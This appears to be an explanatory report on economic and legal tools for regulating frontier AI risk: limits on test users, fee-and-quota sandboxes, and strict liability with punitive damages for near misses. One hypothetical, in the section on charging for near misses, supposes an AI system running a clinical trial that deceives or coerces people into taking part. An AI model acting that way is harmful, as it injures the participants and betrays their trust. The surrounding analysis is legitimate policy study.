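A regulator that cannot find out what developers believe might charge them all the same rate per user. This works in the second period, when the regulator wants either everyone to have the system, which it can achieve with a tax of zero, or no one to have it, which it can achieve with a tax equal to the full price. But in the first period it wants a test of a particular size, and under a single rate more optimistic developers run larger tests. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the best single rate balances the resulting errors in test size on average and generally falls short of the first best.

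They do not estimate the size of the shortfall. Suppose, in the example, that half of developers share the regulator's belief and the other half think the risk is a third as large. Ignoring the developer's own small share of the harm, the best single rate leads the first group to test on 3% of households and the second on 9%. The average value is 0.59 per household instead of 0.63, a loss of about 6%. If half of developers are instead certain that the system is harmless, the loss is 10%. The loss becomes serious only when the disagreement is extreme. If the regulator believes there is a one in ten chance that the system is harmless, while half of developers are certain that it is, the best rate loses 40% of the value of testing.

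### A limit on test users

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first either permits full release or limits the number of first-period users. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the example, it would allow a test on 6% of households. Every developer wants more users than that, so each stops at the limit, whatever it believes about the risk. This achieves the first best without the regulator having to ask developers about their beliefs.

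The regulator still needs to know much else, including how much users gain, how bad the harm might be and how much a test of each size would reveal. The proof also assumes that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. This assumption matters little in the example, because a developer that owes no damages would run a smaller test than the regulator allows only if it expected harm of more than 10 per person.

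Similar arrangements already exist. Since 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. American and German regulators run controlled trials of self-driving vehicles. In the 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues compare their policy to the way many countries test and approve new medicines.

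The limit has another advantage when the developer cannot pay much. In an appendix to the latest version, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone agrees about the risk and that the tax in each period cannot exceed the developer's revenue in that period, a simple form of the judgment-proof problem. If the developer pays after the harm, it owes at most 10 per user in the example and expects to owe this half the time, for an expected payment of 5. Adding its own expected harm of 0.2 brings its cost per user to 5.2. Each user brings in 10, so it releases the system to everyone.

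An advance tax also fails under this constraint, because it should be 19.8 per user but the developer cannot pay more than 10. The developer then loses only its own expected harm of 0.2 per test user, while society loses a net 10. The developer is therefore willing to release the system to the whole population as a "test". The tax still works in the second period, because a developer that must hand over all its revenue has no reason to sell a harmful system. A limit on users works in both periods because it does not require the developer to pay anything.

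The table compares these rules by the regulator's estimate of the risk, with the two periods added together. Never releasing the system is worth zero.

| Rule | Risk the developer sees | Households using it in period one | Value per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | All or a third | 100% | −20 |
| Full liability | All | 6% | 0.63 |
| Full liability | A third | 100% | −5 |
| Advance tax on current harm | A third | 17% | 0.35 |
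| Best single tax rate | All for half of developers, a third for the rest | 3% or 9% | 0.59 |
| Advance tax, at most equal to revenue | All | 100% | −5 |
| Limit on test users, then approval | All or a third | 6% | 0.63 |

### Prices and quantities

Economists have long debated whether to regulate through prices, such as taxes, or quantities, such as limits. In the standard comparison, Martin Weitzman's 1974 model, firms know their own costs and the planner does not. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise the result, limits are better when the firm's marginal costs are flatter than the marginal benefits to society, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large mistake in the quantity.

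In the running example, suppose the regulator knows that each unit of *x* does 6 of expected harm, but does not know whether the developer earns 15*x* − 6*x*² or 9*x* − 6*x*². The best level of *x* is 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A tax of 6 per unit leads the developer to choose the best level in either case, whereas a limit of 0.5 loses 0.375 of net benefit in both.

Now suppose that development is harmless up to *x* = 0.25 and that each unit beyond that does more harm than the last, at a rate of 24*x* − 6. This rate is again 6 at *x* = 0.5, but it reaches 12 at 0.75. The best levels are now 0.58 and 0.42. The tax of 6 still leads to 0.75 and 0.25 and loses 0.5 in each case, while the limit of 0.5 loses only 0.125. A limit is therefore more attractive if danger rises steeply with capability, even when everyone agrees about the danger.

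Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a limit for a different reason. In their model, the regulator cannot see the developer's opinion of the harm. Their result also applies only to taxes that charge the same amount for every user. They show that a discontinuous tax can have exactly the same effect as the limit. Under this tax, the developer pays nothing if it tests on the right number of people, and otherwise loses its revenue and pays a penalty larger than the future profits it hopes to gain from testing. The regulator could also get the same result by paying a large enough subsidy to any developer that tests on the right number of people.

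A tax of this kind amounts to a limit with a fine for breaking it, and the regulator needs the same information to set either one. The practical comparison is therefore between a constant tax rate, which leaves the developer some choice over the size of the test, and a rule that sets the size.

Taxes also do better when there is nothing to learn from a test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a case in which only the first period matters. The best policy then permits the release if the expected harm is below the planner's threshold and forbids it otherwise. A tax equal to the price would prevent the release just as well. So if the developer plans to publish a model's weights, private beliefs give the regulator no reason to prefer a limit to a tax.

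### Whose estimate counts

Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the planner's beliefs when they call their policy the first best. They assume that the developer and the regulator hold their beliefs "dogmatically", so neither takes the other's opinion as evidence. In this model, a developer that disagrees with the regulator is wrong by definition, even if it knows its own system far better.

In the running example, if the regulator is right that the chance of catastrophe is 0.06*x*, letting the developer go to *x* = 0.83 instead of 0.5 loses 0.67. If the developer is right that the chance is 0.02*x*, holding the developer to 0.5 instead of 0.83 loses the same amount. An observer who gave each side an even chance of being right would choose a tax of 4 per unit, which would lead to *x* = 0.67 and lose only 0.17 in either case.

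Guerreiro and colleagues accept that pricing risk through liability works well when developers have much better information than regulators, the two disagree little about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. They see this as the US approach, which relies mainly on existing tort and consumer law after harm occurs. They consider limits better when disagreement is large and damages are hard to collect or to trace to a particular model. They place the European Union closer to this second approach because its AI Act bans some uses and provides for testing in regulatory sandboxes.

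It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer is confident because its own tests went well or because it has invested billions and wants to believe the system is safe. Liability leaves the decision to the developer, which can use what it knows but can also act on wishful thinking. A limit on users protects against that wishful thinking, but it applies even when the developer's confidence is justified.

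The second stage of the policy reduces this problem somewhat, because both sides see the test results before the regulator decides on full release. But the regulator has to be able to interpret them. In their 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues cite a count of 81 large AI models, 71 of them developed by industry alone and two by governments. They conclude that testing and approval would require heavy public investment in computing power and expertise.

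### The choice of what to build

The latest version of the model starts after the developer has designed its system. In the original 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues also had the developer choose how novel to make the system. More novel systems are more useful but cost more to develop, and their harm is more uncertain. The 2023 results were less favourable to testing and approval.

They first considered systems that nobody can test before release or withdraw afterwards. In this case, without regulation, developers always choose too much novelty, and an upper limit on novelty is enough to achieve the best outcome for society.

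When beta testing is possible, an unregulated developer may also choose too little novelty. In a numerical example, the developer chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases the system immediately. A planner that had to release immediately would choose 0.16, but one that can test first chooses 10.7, because it can try a far more ambitious system and withdraw it unless it proves harmless. The developer would also choose 10.7 if it had to run the same test, but it doesn't test voluntarily because it would lose its first-period profits. A regulator that banned very novel systems would rule out the best choice in this example.

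Requiring both a test and approval does not generally solve the problem. The regulator approves any system that does more good than harm, and the developer still ignores the harm that approved systems do. As long as this harm grows with novelty, the developer pursues too much novelty. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), a plain-language account of the 2023 version, reported that safety tests alone were unlikely to be an effective check.

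In the running example, releasing a finished system with capability *x* has a social value of 6*x* − 6*x*², which is positive at every level below 1. A regulator that approves anything with a positive social value will approve *x* = 0.9, which is worth 0.54, and also *x* = 0.99, which is worth only about 0.06. The developer knows this, so it builds a system just short of *x* = 1.

The regulator could announce that it will approve only *x* = 0.5. Guerreiro and colleagues considered such a policy in 2024 and found that it would reach the first best if developers believed it. But once a developer has built a system with *x* = 0.9, the regulator does better by approving it than by letting it go to waste, and the developer can foresee this.

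In March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues removed the choice of novelty from their model and claimed for the first time that testing and approval achieve the social optimum. This is correct for a developer that has finished its system and only has to decide how many users it will have. Their earlier finding still applies when a developer is deciding what to build, and the developer then needs some further reason not to make the system too novel.

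Liability can work as long as beliefs do not differ too much. In the 2023 version, where everyone agrees about the risk, full liability leads the developer to choose the right level of novelty, run the right test and make the right release decision. If damages cannot exceed revenue, combining liability with mandatory testing comes close to that result when the test is short compared with the system's later use. An optimistic developer would still build something too risky, because it chooses what to build before any test results can change its mind.

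### Reading the restricted release of Mythos

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its social risks. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos, as "precisely" the kind of beta testing their model predicts.

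Accounts of the announcement suggest that Project Glasswing was mainly meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. In the model, time and testing only reveal how harmful a system is, whereas Glasswing was also meant to reduce the harm.

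Anthropic's release plan also differed from the two-period model, in which the regulator tests a system and then decides whether to release that same system. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend to release Mythos Preview to the public and would use the findings for future Claude models. The test users were selected partners, so their use could reveal a lot about what Mythos Preview finds but less about what criminals would do with it.

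As with the pilot in the previous section, an unregulated developer would run a beta test only if it bore much of the harm itself. In the example with 99 households and an expected harm of 0.2, χ would have to be above 50.

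## A flat fee with a hard limit on development

The regulator has to know how much a test of each size will reveal to set the limit on test users described in the previous section. Even frontier AI developers often can't say whether their next model will expose a danger, or at what stage. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) therefore look for a rule that protects the public whatever the developer learns. They propose a fixed fee for taking part, with no further charge up to a quota and a ban on exceeding it.

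### A developer that learns in private

In the model, a technology is either safe or harmful. The developer raises the technology's level *l* from zero and can stop at any point, but cannot lower it. The level can stand for the computing power used in training, the state of research or the number of users. As the level rises, the developer may learn whether the technology is safe, but the regulator does not see what the developer learns.

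Let *μ* be the probability that the technology is safe. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the developer receives *l* if the technology is safe and −exp(*Cl*) if it is harmful, so the benefit grows steadily and the harm exponentially. Society gains as much as the developer if all goes well, but the developer bears only a share *β* of the harm. The expected payoffs of the developer and the regulator are

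*U*(*μ*, *l*) = *μl* − (1 − *μ*)exp(*Cl*)

*V*(*μ*, *l*) = *μl* − (1 − *μ*)exp(*Cl*)/*β*.

The developer and the regulator would each stop where the expected harm from one more level equals its benefit. The developer's stopping point is (1/*C*) ln[*μ*/((1 − *μ*)*C*)], and the regulator's is (1/*C*) ln[*μβ*/((1 − *μ*)*C*)]. If *C* and *β* are both 0.1 and both sides are 90% confident that the technology is safe, then before any learning or payment the developer would stop at about 45 and the regulator at about 22. Society's expected payoff is 10.8 at level 22 and −49.5 at level 45. With no development it is −1, because the formula includes a small harm even at level zero.

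### The search for the best guarantee

The regulator announces a schedule *φ*(*l*), the amount the developer owes if it stops at level *l*. For each schedule, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how badly the regulator could do if the developer's learning took the least favourable form. They then choose the schedule with the best worst case:

max over *φ* of [ min over learning processes of E[*V*(*μ*, *l*\*) + *φ*(*l*\*)] ].

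Here *l*\* is the level at which the developer chooses to stop and *μ* is its belief at that point. The regulator counts the payment as a gain. The main restriction on learning is that the developer cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If it is 90% confident today, it cannot expect to be 95% confident tomorrow, because possible good news must balance possible bad news.

The regulator assumes the worst only about what the developer learns. It still trusts its 90% estimate and weighs benefits against harms, so this approach is much less cautious than assuming that the technology is harmful.

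Theorem 1 gives a schedule that achieves the best guarantee:

*φ*(*l*) = *λ*\* if *l* ≤ *L*\*, and infinity if *l* > *L*\*.

The quota *L*\* is the level that maximises *U* + *V* at the initial belief. The fee *λ*\* is what the developer would expect to gain by going to *L*\* without learning anything. In the example, the quota is about 28 and the fee about 23.6.

The proof starts with the case where the developer learns nothing. The developer won't take part at a loss, so the regulator can get at most the two sides' combined gain, which is largest when development stops at 28. No schedule can guarantee the regulator more than that. The fee and quota deliver exactly this amount in this case, and learning can't make the regulator worse off. If bad news makes the developer stop early, the regulator would also have wanted it to stop, because the regulator is more cautious at every belief. Otherwise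 the developer goes to 28, as it would have without learning.

For example, suppose a test at level 10 exposes half of all harmful technologies. The developer stops at 10 if the test exposes harm and continues to 28 if it doesn't. This raises society's expected payoff, excluding the fee, from 8.8 to 15.6.

### What the fee, the zero tax and the quota do

The fee raises revenue without affecting when the developer stops, because it is the same at every level of development. It is so high that a developer that expects to learn nothing is only just willing to pay it. A developer that expects to learn something has more reason to take part, because it can stop if the news is bad. But the fee leaves a developer that expects to learn nothing with no profit to cover set-up costs, so it would not take part if it first had to spend 5 on laboratories.

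The developer must also pay the fee at the start. If the regulator let the developer reach level 10 for free and charged 23.6 for going further, a developer that had learned nothing would stop at 10, because continuing to 28 would earn it only another 14.8. Society's payoff at level 10 is 6.3, less than at 22 or 28.

With no marginal tax or subsidy below the quota, the developer can still act on bad news. Suppose its confidence falls to 20% at level 10. Without a subsidy it stops, as the regulator would want, but with a subsidy of 0.5 per level it continues to almost level 22, which leaves society worse off by another 46. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a zero rate does at least as well as any steady subsidy with the same guarantee, whatever the developer wants or learns. They connect this with the law professor Hilary Allen's complaint that financial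 regulators have become "cheerleaders and sponsors" of the innovations they selected for special treatment.

The quota stops even a developer that has grown more confident. The regulator would like to let the developer continue if its confidence is strong enough, but cannot tell strong confidence from weak. Asking does not help, since any developer that wants to continue will claim to be confident.

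The quota of 28 is higher than the regulator's own choice of 22 because a higher quota allows a higher fee. Moving from 22 to 28 lowers society's payoff by 2.0 and raises the fee by 4.6. This is a real gain only if *V* leaves out the developer's profits. A measure of society's welfare would normally include them, in which case the fee only transfers money from the developer.

The 2025 version treats payments in this second way. It drops the fee and sets the quota at the regulator's own optimum, 22 here, so the regulator no longer needs to know what the developer stands to gain. If public revenue has some extra value because other taxes are costly, the quota lies in between, at about 23.6 for the 20 cents per dollar used earlier.

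A quota of 22 is also more credible than one of 28. Once the regulator has collected a fee of 23.6 for permission to go to 28, it does better by cutting the quota to 22. A developer that foresees this will not pay the fee, because the permission would be worth only 19 after the cut.

### How a linear tax can fail

Suppose the regulator instead charges 0.81 per level, with no quota. The fee equals the expected harm to others from one more level at level 22, so a developer that learns nothing stops there. Now suppose that beyond level 22, incidents or failed tests start to reveal whether the technology is harmful, but only slowly. Each further level without either then makes the developer a little more confident that the technology is safe.

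At level 30, the developer needs to be 93.7% confident to continue, while the regulator would want 95.3%. At level 60, the figures are 99.5% and 99.8%. If bad news arrives at just the right rate, a developer that has seen none stays barely confident enough to continue at every level, though the regulator would always prefer it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The developer reads the evidence correctly, but at high levels it accepts nearly twice the risk the regulator would.

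Most harmful technologies are found to be harmful early in their development. But there is a 0.4% chance that the technology is harmful and still reaches level 60, where it does harm of about 4,000, compared with 90 at level 22. Society's expected payoff is −9 if the maximum level is 60 and −41 if it is 100, and it keeps falling as the maximum rises. Without any learning, society's expected payoff under the same tax would have been 10.8.

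The tax still helps a lot, since without it the comparable figure is −171 at a maximum of 60. Its main fault in this example is the constant rate. If the total tax at each level equalled the expected harm to others, calculated at the initial 90% belief, it would rise so steeply that even a developer certain its technology was safe would stop at 24. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a steep enough tax protects the regulator, and they treat the quota as the extreme case of such a tax.

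But a steep tax works only if the regulator knows roughly what the developer gains. If a developer gained ten times as much from each level as society did, perhaps by taking customers from rivals, it would pay the steep tax and go to level 45, but a quota would still stop it. The 2025 version shows that only a hard limit guards against unlimited losses when the regulator knows neither what the developer will learn nor what it wants.

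Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar result for consumption that harms others. If the regulator does not know how individual demand relates to the harm from each extra unit, a ceiling gives the best worst-case outcome. If it knows the direction of that relationship, a uniform tax can be best. By analogy, a regulator that knew whether the most eager users of AI were also the most dangerous might not need a ceiling.

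A linear tax does not always fail this badly. In another of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, society's consumption grows exponentially with the level if the technology is safe and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful. The regulator's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. The regulator's payoff under weak optimism levels off at about −3 if the developer's risk aversion is 1.6, but falls without limit if the developer's is 1.4.

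Koh and Sanguanmoo think weak optimism is likely when the danger is a rare disaster such as a financial crash, a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, because each step without one is reassuring. They offer this as a reply to Sam Altman's case for learning through release. They also see weak optimism in AI scientists who voice concern about powerful systems but keep building them. That evidence is thin, because pressure from rivals would explain the same behaviour. The calculation gives a worst case that requires bad news to arrive at a very particular rate, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

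### A quota that moves with the evidence

A permanently fixed quota would hold back a technology even after everyone knew it was safe. Theorem 3 of the 2024 version covers a regulator that also learns, though never more than the developer. The quota rises and falls with the regulator's confidence. At each level, the regulator asks whether going further is worth the risk, given what it knows and expects to learn, and assumes that the developer knows nothing more. The fee is still fixed at the start and equals the developer's expected gain under the moving quota.

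The regulator should change the quota only in response to its own evidence. In the example, under the 2025 version's rule, a regulator that sees the test result at level 10 stops the developer there if the result is bad and otherwise raises the quota from 22 to 29. If the developer reports a good result that the regulator cannot check, the quota stays at 22.

In the previous section, a regulator that had announced a strict standard was tempted to approve a finished system that exceeded it. A quota on development avoids this temptation if the regulator can enforce it as the work proceeds, though lobbying could still weaken the quota. The 2025 version shows that the regulator never has an alternative that is at least as good against every possible developer and better against some. When a developer reaches the quota, the regulator still cannot rule out that the developer is only weakly optimistic,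 so it has reason to enforce the limit. If it had instead promised a reward for reaching the quota, it would be tempted to cancel the reward halfway so that pessimistic developers would stop.

People may also learn about a technology just by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and find that the regulator gets the best guarantee by capping the level in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. Suppose the benefits and harms in the example recur in each of two years, and everyone learns after the first year whether the technology is harmful. The best first-year quota falls from 22 to 15, because a harmful technology will remain at whatever level it has reached. In the second year, the regulator keeps the quota at 15 if the technology is harmful and removes the quota if the technology is safe.

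A speed limit also gives people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this as a chance that a harmful technology becomes safe over time, and they assume this chance is no greater at higher levels of the technology than at lower ones. Their result still holds, with a quota that accounts for this chance.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Koh and Sanguanmoo present their rule as a justification for regulatory sandboxes, legal arrangements that let a firm test a new product with supervision, lighter rules and limits on the test. Financial sandboxes may limit the length of the test, the number of customers or the type of product. The British regulator initially gave firms six months to test, and it excluded derivatives based on cryptocurrencies. To grow beyond the limits, a firm has to convince the regulator that its product benefits consumers.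 Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British sandbox led new financial technology firms to raise 15% more capital. The estimate suggests that the sandbox helped firms, but does not show whether the sandbox prevented harm.

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2026. Developers can use one to build and test a system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authorities, before putting it on the market. Developers remain liable for damage to third parties.

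Joining the sandbox is voluntary, however, and a developer can build the same system outside it under the Act's ordinary rules. Article 57 therefore offers light treatment similar to that below the quota, but without imposing a quota. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer that refuses the terms cannot develop the technology at all. Drug trials are closer to the model, because a company cannot sell an untested medicine. In the United States, the company tests the drug on more people in each phase, and either the company or the regulator can end the trial.

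### What planning for the worst case costs

The guarantee reduces society's expected payoff most when the developer learns a lot and the regulator doesn't. The table gives that payoff in the example, excluding fees and taxes, if the technology cannot go beyond level 60. In the last column, bad news arrives at the rate that keeps the developer barely willing to continue. This cannot happen under a quota, so the quota rows repeat the figures for no learning.

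| Rule | No learning | Test at level 10 exposes half of harmful technologies | Test at level 10 exposes all | Weak optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge or quota | −49.5 | −44.6 | 51.3 | −171 |
| Tax of 0.81 per level | 10.8 | 14.9 | 51.3 | −9.4 |
| Quota of 28 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 8.8 |
| Quota of 22 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Quota starting at 22, regulator sees any test result | 10.8 | 15.7 | 51.3 | 10.8 |

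When only the developer sees a conclusive test result, the quota of 22 loses two thirds of the possible gain, while the linear tax loses none. If the regulator sees the result too, the quota also loses none. This is a strong argument for public spending on testing, since a regulator that can check results itself can be much less restrictive.

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that robustness sacrifices little. If the regulator learns fast, it adjusts the quota. If it learns slowly, rules without a quota can do so badly that even a regulator relying on its own probabilities, instead of the worst case, would want one, as long as it gives some weight to a wide range of possibilities. This argument supports having some quota, but not necessarily one of 22. If the regulator sees an even chance that the test at level 10 will reveal the truth to the developer, and otherwise expects the developer to learn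 nothing, it would set the quota at 29 and expect a payoff of 15.7, compared with 13.9 at a quota of 22. If it were 90% sure that the test would work, and still ruled out weak optimism, it would do best with no quota, expecting a payoff of about 41 instead of 16.

A low quota can also do harm that the example leaves out, such as delaying a medical treatment that AI would have helped to find. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation as having its own benefits and risks, much like the technology it is meant to control.

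The guarantee also takes the initial estimate of the danger as given. In the example, the regulator would set a quota of 29 if it were 95% confident the technology was safe, 14 at 80% and zero at 50%. The model assumes that the developer starts with the same estimate, so it does not settle the disagreements in the previous section.

### Measuring the level and paying for harm

The regulator must be able to see how far development has gone. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but a developer with a fixed allowance has a strong incentive to get more capability out of it, so the danger can grow even if the quota stays the same. The number of users is a poor measure of what a system can do or how the developer uses it internally. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a quota can cover several such measures at once, at least if the regulator does not learn, but each added measure gives the regulator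 more to inspect.

The assumption that development is irreversible fits research findings and published model weights better than it fits a service that the developer can switch off. If the developer could withdraw the service without lasting harm, the best quota would be looser, because briefly going a little past 22 might be a way to learn while doing little damage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that payments cannot depend on the harm that actually occurs. They doubt that full liability is feasible, because the harm may appear only in the distant future and may exceed what the developer can pay.

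An appendix to the 2024 version adds liability up to a cap. In the example, a developer that can pay at most 100 covers all the harm to others up to level 24. Beyond that, the damages it pays stop rising while its profits keep growing. If it has learned nothing, it expects to keep 10.8 by stopping at level 22 and 21.5 by going to level 45. Without a quota, it therefore goes to 45, as it would if it were not liable.

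## Liability when damages exceed what the developer can pay

Limited assets weaken liability in the running example too. Full liability led the developer to choose *x* = 0.5 because it could pay damages of 100. If a court could collect only 20, the developer would lose 20 in a catastrophe, however bad the catastrophe was, so it would expect to pay 0.06*x* × 20 = 1.2*x*. It would choose *x* = 0.9, where 12 − 12*x* = 1.2. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 3% to 5.4%, and social value would fall from 1.5 to 0.54.

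If the damage doubled to 200, this developer would still choose 0.9. The best level would then be zero, and social value at 0.9 would be −4.86.

The developer also has less reason to take precautions. The testing and containment from the first section cost 1 per unit of *x* and cut the risk by two thirds. This saves a developer that can pay in full 4 per unit in expected damages. A developer with assets of 20 saves only 0.8, so it skips the precautions because they cost more than they save it.

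The damage from a catastrophe can easily exceed a firm's assets. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and a $16 trillion cost to the United States from Covid-19. A few of the largest technology companies could pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but none could pay for a loss as large as Covid-19's.

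### Negligence and strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a remedy within tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. He first addresses a different gap, in the law of negligence. In most American cases, the victim must prove that the defendant was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, points out that courts do not consider whether reasonable care required not building or deploying a system. Similarly, after a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Therefore, if the developer in the running example follows standard practice, it owes nothing and goes to *x* = 1.

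Weil prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He wants courts or legislatures to extend this rule to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

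For a developer with few assets, strict liability can be worse than a negligence rule. Suppose courts know about the precaution that costs 1 per unit and consider it negligent to skip it. The developer then takes the precaution, because doing so avoids all liability and saves it 1.2 per unit. It chooses *x* = 0.92, and social value is 3.21. Under strict liability, the precaution only reduces the damages the developer expects to pay from 1.2 to 0.4 per unit. That saving of 0.8 is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it and social value is 0.54.

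This advantage of negligence depends on whether a court can determine what the developer should have done. Weil doubts that courts can do this for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, while negligence only requires established ones.

### Charging for near misses

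Strict liability alone doesn't help when the developer cannot pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages to compensation when an AI system causes harm its developer can pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer then pays for the larger risk before a catastrophe can bankrupt it or destroy the courts.

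In the running example, suppose warning incidents occur with probability 0.3*x*, do no damage themselves and never coincide with the catastrophe. If the developer owes *P* per incident, its expected payments per unit of *x* are 0.06 × 20 for the catastrophe and 0.3 × *P* for incidents. When *P* is 16, these add up to 6, the full expected harm per unit of *x*. A developer with assets of 20 can pay 16 per incident, so it again chooses *x* = 0.5.

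A tort suit needs an injured plaintiff. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

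### What a court would have to estimate

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for a plaintiff's punitive award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm for which victims could never collect damages. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the harm the developer should have expected to cause and could have paid for. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It would be 1 if halving the chance of such injuries also halved the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it cut that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the harms in *C*ₜ.

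Weil expects *C*ₜ to be fairly easy to estimate, because it is "really just a matter" of how much compensable harm the system has actually done. But actual harm can replace expected harm only if the incident was almost certain. In the clinical trial, *C*ₜ is $10 million if the developer should have expected the deception. If there was only a one in ten chance of it, *C*ₜ is $1 million, and each plaintiff should receive $200 million instead of $20 million. Without the larger award, developers whose systems caused no incident would pay nothing, and those whose systems did would not pay enough to cover the shortfall. In the running example, a court that charged only for the uncollectable expected harm, without dividing by the chance of an incident, would charge 2.4 at *x* = 0.5 instead of 16. The developer would then choose *x* = 0.73.

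*N* is harder to estimate. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. The sum would be a lower bound, since experts will miss some possibilities. For the worst cases, the court must also put a dollar value on human extinction. At $10 million per life, close to the figures American agencies use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, not counting future generations.

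Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large that risk is, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it knows how the system failed. His rules limit this advantage, because the jury may use the incident to decide which dangers to examine but must estimate their probability from what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

In the running example, moderate errors in the court's estimate of uncollectable harm reduce social value only a little. If the court underestimates that harm by half and charges 8 per incident, the developer goes to 0.7 and social value is 1.26. If the court estimates only a tenth of the harm, social value falls to 0.72. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of two. In a 2023 survey cited by Friedman, the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while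 a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more.

### Legal objections

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few AI developers will have shown. Weil argues that this requirement doesn't fit a main purpose of punitive damages, deterring conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. State courts could drop the requirement, but he doubts they could do so for AI alone. They would also have to accept damages for risks that never materialised, which has no precedent. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely.

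The awards may also be too large to be constitutional. Each participant in the clinical trial would receive punitive damages of 200 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. But an ordinary statute can't override a constitutional limit, so the legislation he hopes for may not solve this problem. A legislature could perhaps avoid it by imposing a tax or fee on incidents instead.

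Strict liability faces resistance as well. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance against injury more expensive. Geistfeld's view has some influence on courts and lawmakers because he leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's principles on AI liability.

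Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a stopgap until regulators write proper rules. They worry that tort law will develop too slowly and that reckless developers will ignore it. Weil accepts both concerns and would address them by legislating in advance and making insurance compulsory.

### Rare warnings and hidden ones

Punitive damages work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The developer in the example can't pay more than 20 per incident, so incidents must occur with a probability of at least 0.24*x*, four times that of the catastrophe. If incidents were only as likely as the catastrophe, even a charge of 20 would leave the developer at 0.8. Weil argues that a thousand near misses per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times what a developer and its insurers can pay,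 while ten would probably not be enough to deter the most extreme risks.

A developer might also prevent the incidents that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a filter costing 1 per unit of *x* stops every incident but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The filter saves the developer 4.8 per unit in punitive damages, so the developer buys it and chooses *x* = 0.82. Social value falls to 0.08, which is lower than under strict liability without punitive damages.

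Weil recognises this danger. His formula raises the award per incident as incidents become rarer, so that a developer gains nothing by suppressing only some of them. But the developer's limited assets are again a problem. If it halves the rate of incidents, the award should double from 16 to 32, but the developer can pay only 20, so its expected punitive damages fall from 4.8 per unit to 3. If it eliminates incidents altogether, courts have no case in which to award punitive damages.

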